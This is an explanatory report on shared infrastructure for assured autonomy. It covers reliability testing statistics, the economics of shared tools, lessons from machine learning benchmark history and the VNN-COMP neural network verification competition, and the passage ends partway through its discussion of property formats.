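# Shared benchmarks, datasets and open verification tools for assured autonomy

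## Assured autonomy and why its shared infrastructure is under-supplied

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a drone that inspects mines or a robot that photographs the inside of a nuclear plant, acts without direct human control. Assured autonomy means having evidence that such a system behaves acceptably in its intended conditions. Engineers have long produced this kind of evidence for airliners and reactors, where the operating environment stays within tight limits and people handle the exceptional cases. Autonomous systems often have neither of these safeguards, and many contain software whose behaviour nobody explicitly programmed.

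The evidence comes from mathematical proof, testing, simulation and service records. Much of it depends on resources that one laboratory or company could build and all the others could use, such as test problems, datasets, and programs that check other programs. These resources are scarcer than the demand for them would suggest.

### The vocabulary, on one vehicle

One example can introduce most of the field's terms. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) describes a small underwater vehicle from a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) research programme. The vehicle must follow a pipe or cable along the seabed without hitting anything. It has no GPS, currents push it off course, and it uses sonar to perceive its surroundings.

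A neural network divides the sonar picture into regions, such as pipe and seabed. The network is a learning-enabled component, meaning a part of the system whose behaviour comes from data. Engineers can check an ordinary component against its written specification. For a learned component, the specification is the set of training examples, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. If none of those examples shows a pipe half buried in silt, nothing specifies what the network should do when it encounters one.

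The operational design domain is the stated conditions in which the builders intend the system to work. For this vehicle, it might cover depth, speed of the current, type of seabed and distance from other traffic. Many deployed systems are reliable only within such a domain, and Farrell and colleagues regard that as a sensible engineering choice in many cases because it makes deployment feasible.

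An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim here might be that the vehicle will not strike an obstacle while it inspects a pipe in currents below one knot. That claim would depend on narrower claims that the sonar network detects obstacles above a certain size, that the planner keeps the vehicle away from them, and that the vehicle ends its mission before the battery runs down. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, and the argument is only as strong as the weakest claim it depends on.

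Some of that evidence can come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every allowed input, or to find an input that breaks it. For the sonar network, the property might be that it still labels the pipe in a particular picture as pipe when the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 2%, in any combination. Sampling could never cover all those combinations, but a proof would. The proof would apply only to the stated property, so it would not cover the effects of silt.

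A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with agreed scoring rules, which lets people compare verifiers, neural networks or whole vehicles on equal terms. A well-known benchmark for verifiers is ACAS Xu, which is built on small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

### Why one developer runs out of hours

The obvious way to show that a vehicle is safe is to run it for a long time and count the failures, but this requires deciding how long is enough.

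Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run of that length, a large p looks implausible, and statisticians conventionally draw the line at the value of p for which the clean run had only a 5% chance of happening:

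(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero in any series of more than 30 patients. At 100 trials, the rule gives 3% and the exact bound is 2.95%. If failures occur at a constant rate, T hours of operation without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/T per hour.

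Civil aviation sets the hardest target, at most one failure per billion flight hours for each failure condition that could cause a fatal crash. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains this figure by starting from one accident per ten million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps a hundred such conditions, and the allowance is divided equally among them. Setting 3/T equal to one in a billion gives T = 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one vehicle running day and night about 342,000 years, or a fleet of a thousand about 342 years.

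For comparison, Western-built commercial jets flew 1.26 billion hours between 1959 and 2014, according to Boeing figures reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. At the 2014 rate of 56.5 million hours a year, the total would reach about 1.9 billion by the end of 2025, which is still too few hours to test one component to this standard.

Butler and Finelli analyzed this difficulty at NASA long ago, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for an even stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They calculated that with ten copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114,155 years, and budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies. They also examined whether engineers could find bugs, fix them, and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, a fitted trend implied that 23 bugs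 would have to be removed before the failure rate was low enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The amount of testing needed grows with the harm a failure can do, so not every system needs a billion hours. If the owner of the underwater vehicle accepts one lost vehicle per 10,000 hours, the rule requires 30,000 hours without a loss, which ten vehicles could log in about four months.

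Three billion hours is also the favourable case, because it assumes no failures during the test. After one failure the 95% bound rises from about 3/T to about 4.7/T, and the same target then takes 4.7 billion hours. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use Bayesian methods, which update a prior degree of confidence with test results, and similarly find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing that a claim requires. They also drop the assumption that tests are independent, which does not hold for a thousand passes along the same pipe in the same calm week. They found conditions in which a failure-free record gives an assessor less confidence than a record with some failures.

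*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that test results support a reliability claim only if the tests ran on the same version of the software. A developer who retrains the sonar network every month must therefore start collecting evidence again each month, unless a further argument shows that the old results still apply.

Simulation is one way around this, and cheap computing has made it far more powerful than it was when Butler and Finelli wrote. Ten thousand simulators, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in 125 days. But the resulting bound applies to failures in the simulated sea, so someone still has to show that the simulated sea resembles the real one in the respects that make sonar networks fail.

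Bishop, a software reliability researcher at City University in London, argues that developers can claim more than testing alone supports if something outside the software can prevent an accident and if they correct faults that show up in service. Suppose an independent safeguard catches 99 out of 100 dangerous failures. The software then needs 30 million failure-free hours instead of three billion, and a thousand vehicles could log 30 million hours in under three and a half years. This result depends heavily on the safeguard being independent of the software. Butler and Finelli challenged the same assumption for separately written versions of a program, because establishing independence for very rare failures would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

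An assessor who already has good reason to think a vehicle reliable can also reach the same conclusion after much less test driving. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports calculations in which this reduces the testing to a feasible amount. The prior confidence has to come from evidence other than the test driving, such as proofs about components, a simulator that others have checked, or knowledge of how similar systems have failed.

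Developers can pool their failure-free hours only if they fit the same component and use it in similar conditions, because the rule of three applies to a single system. Ten companies with 300 million such hours each would have three billion between them, but if their systems differ, each is left with its own bound of one failure in a hundred million hours. Sharing helps mostly because common tools, test problems and failure records make each developer's own evidence cheaper to produce and easier for an outsider to believe.

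### Who pays for a tool that everyone can use

If shared tools would help so much, why have the developers not built them already?

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the owner can keep people out. Many people can use a public good at once without depleting it, and nobody can easily exclude them. An open-source verifier comes close to this, because downloading it leaves no less for others and nobody can withdraw the code once it is published. A club good can also serve many people at once but is open only to members, like an incident database that companies pay to join. A commons, such as a fishery, is open to everyone but is depleted by use.

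Real infrastructure tends to combine resources that are depleted by use with resources that are not. A verifier's code does not wear out, but the few people who answer its bug reports have limited time, and a public test set becomes less informative as developers tune their systems to it.

In a hypothetical case, a verification tool costs 1 million to build, and each of ten developers would gain 0.3 million from having it. Together they would gain 3 million, or 2 million after the cost of building it. But a developer who built it alone would lose 0.7 million, so none of them builds it alone.

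If all ten developers split the cost, each pays 0.1 million and comes out 0.2 million ahead. But a developer who expects the tool to be built anyway does better by not contributing, because it keeps the full 0.3 million benefit. Four developers could also cover the cost by paying 0.25 million each, which would leave each of them 0.05 million ahead before the legal costs of the agreement. The other six would pay nothing and gain 0.3 million each, six times as much. Every developer would like this arrangement to exist, but would prefer to be one of the six who don't pay.

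A club pays for the tool by charging each member 0.1 million and excluding everyone else. A small company or university group that would gain only 0.05 million will not join, although giving it access would cost almost nothing. Closed access is also a problem for assurance, because fewer people look for mistakes in the tool, and a regulator may reasonably hesitate to accept a proof from a program that only the applicant's club can inspect.

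With different numbers, the problem can disappear. If one of the ten companies stood to gain 1.2 million, it would build the tool for itself and might well give it away. But the tool would suit that company's networks, and would probably last only as long as the company stayed interested in it.

The 0.3 million is also too low from society's point of view, because it counts only the developer's gains and omits the benefit to others, such as a swimmer whom the vehicle does not hit. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation and for others in the field, makes a related argument. It says that the AI industry gives safety less priority because its value is hard to turn into money, and that this makes safety a good subject for publicly funded academic research. The underwater vehicle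 fits that pattern, since it came out of a US defence research programme and a mostly European group of researchers was later able to use it as a worked example.

### What researchers say is missing

Three reports, from 2020, 2025 and 2026, list what the field lacks. They discuss the missing items more than why the people who would benefit have not paid for them.

The earliest came from the Computing Community Consortium, which brings US computing researchers together to set research directions. In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss, Cooke and colleagues (2020) summarise its workshops and describe a circular problem in which operators need assurance before they can deploy systems at scale, but need deployment at scale to complete the assurance. They attribute much of the trouble to requirements, because nobody has agreed, in terms precise enough to check, what new kinds of autonomous system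 must do. Agreed requirements and evaluation methods could play the role that data sets have played in machine learning, by giving researchers something to compete on and regulators something to adopt. Topcu and colleagues call for new benchmarks and testbeds, a catalogue of existing capabilities and acceptable reference systems, and a network of research institutes to coordinate the work.

In its summary, the National Academies committee contrasts a leading image classifier's 97.0% accuracy on a standard collection of photographs with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers commonly expect. The comparison is a little loose, because the first figure counts errors per photograph and aviation's one-in-a-billion target counts failures per hour of flight. A vehicle that looks at the same object fifty times can correct an early mistake, though it may also repeat it every time.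 The committee concludes that engineers have to build safe systems out of components that fall short of the target, using extra sensors and checks.

The second research gap on the National Academies list is benchmark data. The few public data sets for safety-critical systems cover very few applications. The committee wants each new data set to divide the task into scenarios and state how bad a failure would be in each. Developers would then train a component to keep risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a set limit across a range of possible scenario mixtures.

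An invented example shows why the mixture matters. In open water the sonar network makes an error 2% of the time, and each error means a repeated pass, counted as a loss of 1 unit. Near the legs of a platform it makes an error 0.1% of the time, and each error means a loss of 500 units. If 1% of its work is near platforms, the network's accuracy is 98.0% and the average loss per decision is about 0.025. If 30% of its work is near platforms, accuracy rises to 98.6%, so a leaderboard ranked by accuracy would show an improvement, even though the average loss rises more than sixfold, to 0.164.

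The committee wants such data for components that learn from labelled examples, detect novelty, detect when a system has left its operating domain, learn by trial and reward, or model the human user.

Gap 8 on the same list concerns verification. The committee, whose account runs to the end of 2024, found that researchers were testing their verifiers on small image collections and that the methods were orders of magnitude short of the scale of the perception networks then in use. It asks for work on scale and on more than scale. Proving that a network tolerates small changes to pixels is of limited use if the real threat is a change in the weather, which no simple rule about pixels describes.

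Farrell and colleagues report on a week in June 2024 when 30 people from formal methods, robotics and industry met in the Netherlands. They write that without common ways of evaluating systems, researchers find it difficult to compare approaches, measure progress or move techniques into practice. In the near term, which they define as within ten years, they ask for curated benchmark case studies, standard terminology, standard scoring rubrics, and templates for presenting evidence. Reusable assurance arguments and interoperable tools come later, with the tools placed ten to twenty years away.

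They also point out that choosing a good case study is itself a research problem. The example has to be realistic enough to matter and structured enough to allow a rigorous comparison, and these aims conflict. Machine learning was not central in eight of the eleven case studies at their own workshop, so even a carefully assembled set can have few examples in the areas that most need new methods.

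### The case for keeping things separate

The same reports also offer plenty of support for scepticism about shared infrastructure. Topcu and colleagues write that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the environment, the assumptions and the kinds of fault that the engineers considered. Alur and colleagues observe that a robot spilling water in a laboratory does less harm than one doing so in the home of someone who needs care. The National Academies committee asked for benchmarks, but it also warned that general performance metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety.

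A group at the 2024 workshop scored the case studies from 0 to 5 on various characteristics. All of them scored high on risk, but some scored 5 and others 1 or 2 on how quickly a human would have to take over, and scores for regulation ranged from 1 to 5. These were subjective ratings by a small group, but it is hard to see one test that would suit both a hospital triage assistant and a robot that clears space debris. On this view, money for shared infrastructure would buy benchmarks that suit no sector, and each sector would do better to spend it on its own systems.

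Firms also have legitimate reasons to keep their data private. Sonar surveys of a client's pipeline reveal its location and weak points. A log of near misses may help a competitor or be used in a lawsuit. Recordings from vehicles in public places include people who never agreed to be recorded, and Topcu and colleagues note that merely storing such data creates a risk, because later users may draw inferences that nobody foresaw. They add that cars that share data may make roads safer but reduce their passengers' privacy.

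Sharing can also spread faults. Attackers can poison a common training set, and a mistake in a verifier that every company uses ends up in every company's assurance case.

The objection about context is strong against whole-system benchmarks and against anything that claims to certify a vehicle in general, but much weaker against verifiers. A verifier takes a network and a property, and the mathematics is the same whether its inputs came from sonar or radar. The choice of property has to be local, since only someone who knows the seabed can say which failures matter there. Alur and colleagues take the variety of contexts as a reason to build a common resource containing many different safety problems, so that researchers from separate communities can try their methods on each other's cases.

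The privacy objection applies far more to raw recordings than to scenarios, tools or totals. A company can describe the kind of encounter that confused its sonar network without sharing the survey that recorded it. The description leaves out some detail, which another engineer may need.

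## When a shared benchmark advances a field and when it misleads one

All three reports on missing infrastructure call for shared benchmarks. Machine learning researchers have organised their work around benchmarks for almost forty years, so there is a long record of how benchmarks affect a field. Most of that record concerns speech and photographs, where a wrong answer usually hurts nobody, and not all of it applies to safety.

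### The common task method

In the common task method, organisers publish training data, everyone agrees in advance on a score that a computer can calculate, and a neutral referee runs each entry on test data that the competitors have not seen.

The method grew out of a funding problem. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, accused speech recognition researchers of raising money through glamour and deceit. He complained that their work had been "an experience, not an experiment", because nobody could build on the results. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, Liberman (2010) writes that Pierce's interventions halted most US work on speech recognition and machine translation.

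Jelinek's group at IBM carried on, comparing its algorithms on fixed training and test sets with an automatic score. DARPA took up the idea in the mid-1980s. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), programme manager Allen Sears proposed in 1985 that teams compete for a grant on recordings they had never heard, on condition that they all shared their methods. Charles Wayne, another manager, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model of a type that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then beat the rules decisively a year later, when five more teams took part.

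The tasks were narrow. One early speech task, Resource Management, consisted of requests for information about ships. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) gives the example "Is Puffer's remaining fuel sufficient to arrive in port at the present speed?"

Researchers complained that constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten, but Liberman credits the method with several lasting benefits. Newcomers could join easily because the task and data were already prepared. DARPA could also show steady progress, which sustained funding for decades before anyone had a successful product. Safety research could also benefit from such evidence of progress.

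The best-known later example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. In its 2012 competition, a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Koch and Peterson note that its design was nearly identical to that of a 1989 network. It was much bigger, with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000, because its builders trained it on graphics cards. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly the following year.

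### What happens when everyone tunes to the same test

Statisticians advise keeping a test set hidden, but by then image researchers had largely stopped doing so. They put their test sets on the internet and adjusted their models against them for years. The obvious danger is overfitting, where a model gets better at the pictures in the test set without getting better at pictures in general.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by rebuilding the test sets. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in the original period and hired online workers to label them under the original instructions. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new tests.

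Every model was less accurate on the new test images than on the original ones, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images, enough to keep random error to about one point, so chance could not explain the drop. Either the models had overfitted to the original images or the new ones were slightly harder.

If overfitting were the cause, the latest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. They tended to lose the least. On CIFAR-10 the results lay close to a straight line:

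new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. For ImageNet, the figure was 1.11. In both cases, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new tests. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were harder, and they almost exactly recovered the old ImageNet scores when they used only the easiest pictures they had collected.

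A benchmark can show which model is better without accurately measuring how often a model will fail. When researchers built a new CIFAR-10 test set by carefully repeating the original procedure, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. An engineer who had used 1.6% in an assurance case would have badly underestimated the error rate, even before the system encountered any new weather.

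Why did so much public tuning do so little damage? Part of the answer is the size of the test. Imagine k people who submit pure guesses to a yes-or-no test with n questions, half with each answer. The luckiest of them will beat 50%, on average by no more than

√(ln k / 2n)

On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, the best of a hundred guessers gains at most 1.5 percentage points from luck, and the best of a million gains at most 2.6. With 120 questions, the best of a hundred can gain up to 14 points. These limits assume that nobody learns from the scores, and a team that combines its luckiest guesses can gain far more.

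The evidence from competitions is mixed, roughly as this calculation would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting when it compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants had tuned their models against the public ranking, while the final ranking came from a separate test set used only once. But Varoquaux, in *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, describes a contest to diagnose autism from brain images in which entrants did overfit the public set. He also found improvements smaller than the noise in medical imaging contests, where a test set might have only 120 cases. A collection of near misses or equipment failures is probably closer to that size than to ImageNet's.

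Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested whether ImageNet model rankings hold on a deliberately very different dataset of the same size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) gives an account of why benchmarking worked when statistical theory suggested that it shouldn't. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because accuracies fail to replicate even between similar data sets.

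*Position* (2026) argues that machine learning should judge work by its ideas. It cites contrary evidence that the winner often depends on the choice of test set, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than a reported gain. Both accounts can be right, because wide gaps between models are hard to reverse and small ones are not. Recht and colleagues' models ranged from 21% to 83% on the old ImageNet test, but the gaps among the top models were small. On the new test, the model in first place fell to third, and the one in fourth, which had scored 0.4 points lower on the old test, rose to first.

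### How benchmarks narrow a field

A correct ranking can still lead too many people to do the same work. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which data sets researchers used in 26,691 papers covering 133 machine learning tasks. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when researchers use all the data sets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. Adjusted for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, and the median reached 0.60. A task with five data sets has that value if they account for 56%, 22%, 12%, 6% and 4% of use. Data sets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Concentration rose more slowly in language research.

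Some of this is healthy. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers have to work on a benchmark together for a while to learn whether it is good, and that few institutions can collect data such as driving logs. The study's own data came from a partly crowdsourced catalogue, so its labels are noisy.

The borrowing they found should worry assurance engineers more than the concentration. In half of the computer vision tasks, at least 71.9% of data set use involved data made for another task. If developers test a mine-inspection drone on street photographs because those were available, a high score is weak evidence of how the drone will perform in a mine.

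Koch and Peterson studied methods instead of data sets, using 45 interviews and 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013. The number on rival approaches stayed level, so their share of the fast-growing field fell. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks. When researchers need a record score to publish, the safest project is a small improvement to the method that holds the record. Earlier papers had often plotted accuracy against the amount of training data, so methods that learned from few examples got credit. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced those plots.

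It is hard to say how much of the narrowing the benchmarks caused. Koch and Peterson make clear that graphics cards, huge data sets and industry money all arrived at about the same time, and that deep learning was extremely successful. They don't claim that the field would have done better otherwise. But models got no credit in accuracy tables for being small, explainable or able to learn from little data, qualities that make a component easier to verify. A safety benchmark that scored only accuracy could push developers towards components that nobody can check.

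### Why safety is a harder case

The table uses invented numbers to compare two obstacle detectors for driverless trucks in a freight yard. It shows what each would do in 100,000 encounters, counting a scraped pallet as one unit of harm.

| Obstacle | Encounters | Harm per miss | Misses by A | Harm from A | Misses by B | Harm from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallet | 99,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 | 1,980 | 1,980 |
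| Vehicle | 900 | 50 | 9 | 450 | 18 | 900 |
| Person | 100 | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,004 | 51,440 | 1,999 | 12,880 |

Detector A is 99.0% accurate and detector B is 98.0%, so A would rank first, even though it would do four times as much harm as B.

Ranking A and B doesn't require knowing precisely how many scraped pallets are as bad as hitting a person. B does 1,440 units more damage than A to pallets and vehicles but misses four fewer people, so it is the better choice whenever missing a person is worse than scraping 360 pallets. People who accept that it is worse can agree on the ranking without agreeing on the figure of 10,000.

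An ordinary test set might not reveal the problem at all. A random sample of 10,000 encounters would include about ten people, and there is roughly a 54% chance that neither detector would miss any of them. The remedy is to collect encounters with people on purpose. In a thousand of these, A would miss about 50 people and B about 10, which is a clear difference. Each operator could then weight the results by how often people actually walk through its yard. (The rule of three still applies, so a claim that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people needs about 300 such encounters without a miss.)

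Conditions will also change after the test. For example, the yard may install new lights or issue a different safety jacket. The National Academies committee reports that machine learning researchers have mostly tested components under expected conditions. Researchers have recently paid more attention to mild disturbances, but have hardly studied whether a system can recover from something nobody predicted. The committee found even less work on evaluating complete systems where they will operate. Testing only a truck's detector would not show whether the truck brakes soon enough to avoid hitting a person it has detected.

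### Choices for the designer

Public test sets have a better record than statisticians expected. They are cheap, anyone can test a model on them without asking permission, and outsiders can find wrong labels. The case for hiding the test is stronger when the set is small, when a good score wins a contract or a permit, or when entrants train on web data that may include the test. When some models have had more training for the task than others, Hardt suggests training all of them on the same task data before comparing them.

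A hidden test needs an independent party to score submissions, and someone has to pay for that work for as long as the benchmark runs. Each score also reveals a little about the hidden data. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes slowing this leak by releasing results only through a differentially private algorithm, which typically adds enough random noise that no single test item noticeably affects the result. For most safety benchmarks, a reasonable compromise is a public set for everyday development and a hidden set that each team may use a few times a year.

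Keeping the problems fixed lets researchers compare this year's systems with those of five years ago, while renewing them discourages memorisation and keeps up with changes in the world. Some researchers have proposed collecting new cases in each round that the current models get wrong, but the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds. Recht and colleagues' procedure is simpler. Every few years, the organisers can collect a new set in the same way as the old one, run the old systems on it, and use the relation between the two sets of scores to connect past results with new ones. To do this, they need a written procedure for collecting the data and old systems that still run.

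A single score gives people a clear target, but it can hide a lot, as the freight yard example shows. Publishing several scores avoids this problem unless someone combines them into a ranking. Hardt uses results from voting theory to argue that the more varied the tasks, the more a combined ranking depends on irrelevant changes.

When a benchmark orders detectors by their average rank across scenarios, a new entrant can change which of two existing detectors leads, even though neither has changed. Suppose detector A beats B in three of five scenarios and loses to it in the other two. A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then a weak detector, C, enters and finishes last in the three scenarios that A won and between B and A in the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's remains 1.6, so B takes the lead. Comparing detectors by expected harm avoids this problem because a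 detector's expected harm does not depend on the other entrants. The organisers can publish results for each scenario and let operators apply their own scenario frequencies and harm weights.

A benchmark's organisers can rank the entries or set a pass mark. The research gives more support to rankings than to pass marks. A ranking is usually enough for a researcher deciding which method to develop, but not for an assurance case, because the best of ten detectors may still be too dangerous to use.

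A pass mark also needs more accurate labels than a ranking does. The Max Planck summary reports that when labellers are unreliable, the best way to compare models is to spend the budget on labelling more items, with one label each. That works for rankings because the wrong labels tend to affect all the entrants. But if 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector scores 99%, and the test cannot show that any detector's error rate is below one in a thousand. So a research benchmark should be used to rank detectors, and an operator should set its own pass mark using carefully checked data from the place where the system will work.

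One drawback of pass marks is that developers gain nothing by exceeding them. This could be useful in assured autonomy, because once several detectors are safe enough for the yard, their developers could compete to make the smallest or the easiest to verify.

### Signs that a benchmark has stopped being informative

The easiest sign to spot that a benchmark may mislead is a score close to the maximum. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. The test has 10,000 digits, so these methods get about 13 wrong, and a new record may depend on one or two hard-to-read digits.

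A benchmark can become uninformative well below that level if the leading entries' scores are too close together. Organisers can check for this by retraining the top few systems with different random starting values. If the order changes from run to run, the ranking at the top is mostly due to luck.

Fresh data can show whether entrants have been fitting their systems to the test items. The organisers collect new items by the original procedure and run both recent and older systems on them. A general drop in scores may only mean the new items are harder. But if the recent systems have lost much of their lead over the older ones, the field has probably been fitting its systems to the original items. A growing gap between scores on public and hidden items points to the same problem.

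The most important comparison for a safety benchmark is between its scores and how safe the scored systems are in use. If scores rise for years while those systems keep causing serious incidents at the same rate, the benchmark is probably measuring the wrong thing. Serious incidents are rare, though, so one operator may wait a very long time for enough of them to make the comparison.

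## Running a common benchmark for neural network verifiers

Verifiers are easier to compare than whole vehicles, because a property of a network either holds or fails. Since 2020, researchers have compared them in a yearly contest called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round. The organisers publish their rules, problems, scoring scripts and results, and report a fair number of their own mistakes, so the contest is a useful model for anyone planning a shared benchmark.

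### Writing down a property

The contest's best-known problem set is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

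The ten properties in the benchmark come from a 2017 paper by Katz, Barrett and colleagues, which introduced an early verifier called Reluplex. The third property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying fast towards the aircraft.

The contest's property language, VNN-LIB, describes the failure instead of the requirement. Slightly shortened, with rounded numbers, the third property looks like this:

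```
(assert (>= X_0 -0.3035))   ; intruder at least 1,500 feet away
(assert (<= X_0 -0.2986))   ; and at most 1,800 feet away
...                         ; limits on the other four inputs
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))       ; "clear of conflict" scores no higher
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))       ; than any of the four turns
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The X values are the network's inputs, rescaled to the range it was trained on, and the Y values are its outputs. A verifier searches for an input that satisfies every line. The property fails if the verifier finds one, which is called a counterexample, and holds if it proves that none exists.

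An instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. The first four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. In the 2026 results, the third property held for 42 networks and failed for three. Those three networks aren't necessarily dangerous, since Katz and colleagues excluded the same three when they first tested the property.

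A proof of this property also rules out only one of the five pieces of advice, so a network that always turned the aircraft the wrong way would satisfy the property.

### Proving it with bounds and splitting

Most of the networks in the contest are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. A toy network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show how the leading verifiers work:

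y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1.5. The simplest method is to work out a range for each neuron and add the ranges. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the property because the method allows both neurons to reach 1 at the same time, which can't happen.

We can now split the inputs at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always zero, and when x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is always zero. So y is at most 1 in both cases, and the property holds for the whole input range.

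A branch-and-bound verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs for the whole set of inputs. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the set and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part, found a counterexample, or run out of time.

Better bounds reduce the amount of splitting. Instead of a fixed range, the verifier can put a straight line above each neuron. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

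y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, which proves the property without any split. Passing lines like these through the network layer by layer is called linear bound propagation.

Straight-line bounds are not always tight enough, however. The function ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) never exceeds 0.5 on the same inputs, but the best pair of straight lines only gives an upper bound of 0.75. Splitting the inputs at zero and bounding each half separately lowers this to 0.5. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2026 combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound, which does this kind of splitting, and ran both on graphics cards.

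ACAS Xu suits this approach because it has only five inputs. Cutting each into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check quickly. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. For pictures, the tools instead split on neurons, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, and rely on good bounds to determine the state of most neurons in advance.

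Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple in 2026. It searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits. SuperSimple solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, while three of the full verifiers solved them all. The gap gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes.

### What the organisers do

The 2026 round took about five months. The organisers invited participants in February, settled the rules by May, gathered problems from April to June, and received the tools by mid-July. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The rules and problems were discussed publicly on GitHub, a website for sharing code.

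All the tools have to read the same files. The organisers supply the networks in ONNX, an open format that most machine learning software can produce. For years they supplied the properties in VNN-LIB 1.0, which had no precise grammar or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers disagreed on details. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) recorded 35 wrong answers from the tool NeuralSAT, all because it had misread the constraints in one benchmark, so its underlying mathematics may have been correct.

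VNN-LIB 1.0 also limited which properties people could specify. It could not relate a network's outputs to its inputs, so the designers of an aircraft taxiing benchmark added connections that copied the inputs into the outputs. It had no sines or cosines, so a group working on power grids built the physics of the grid into the neural network. These workarounds let the tools handle the problems, but made the networks less like the ones engineers use.

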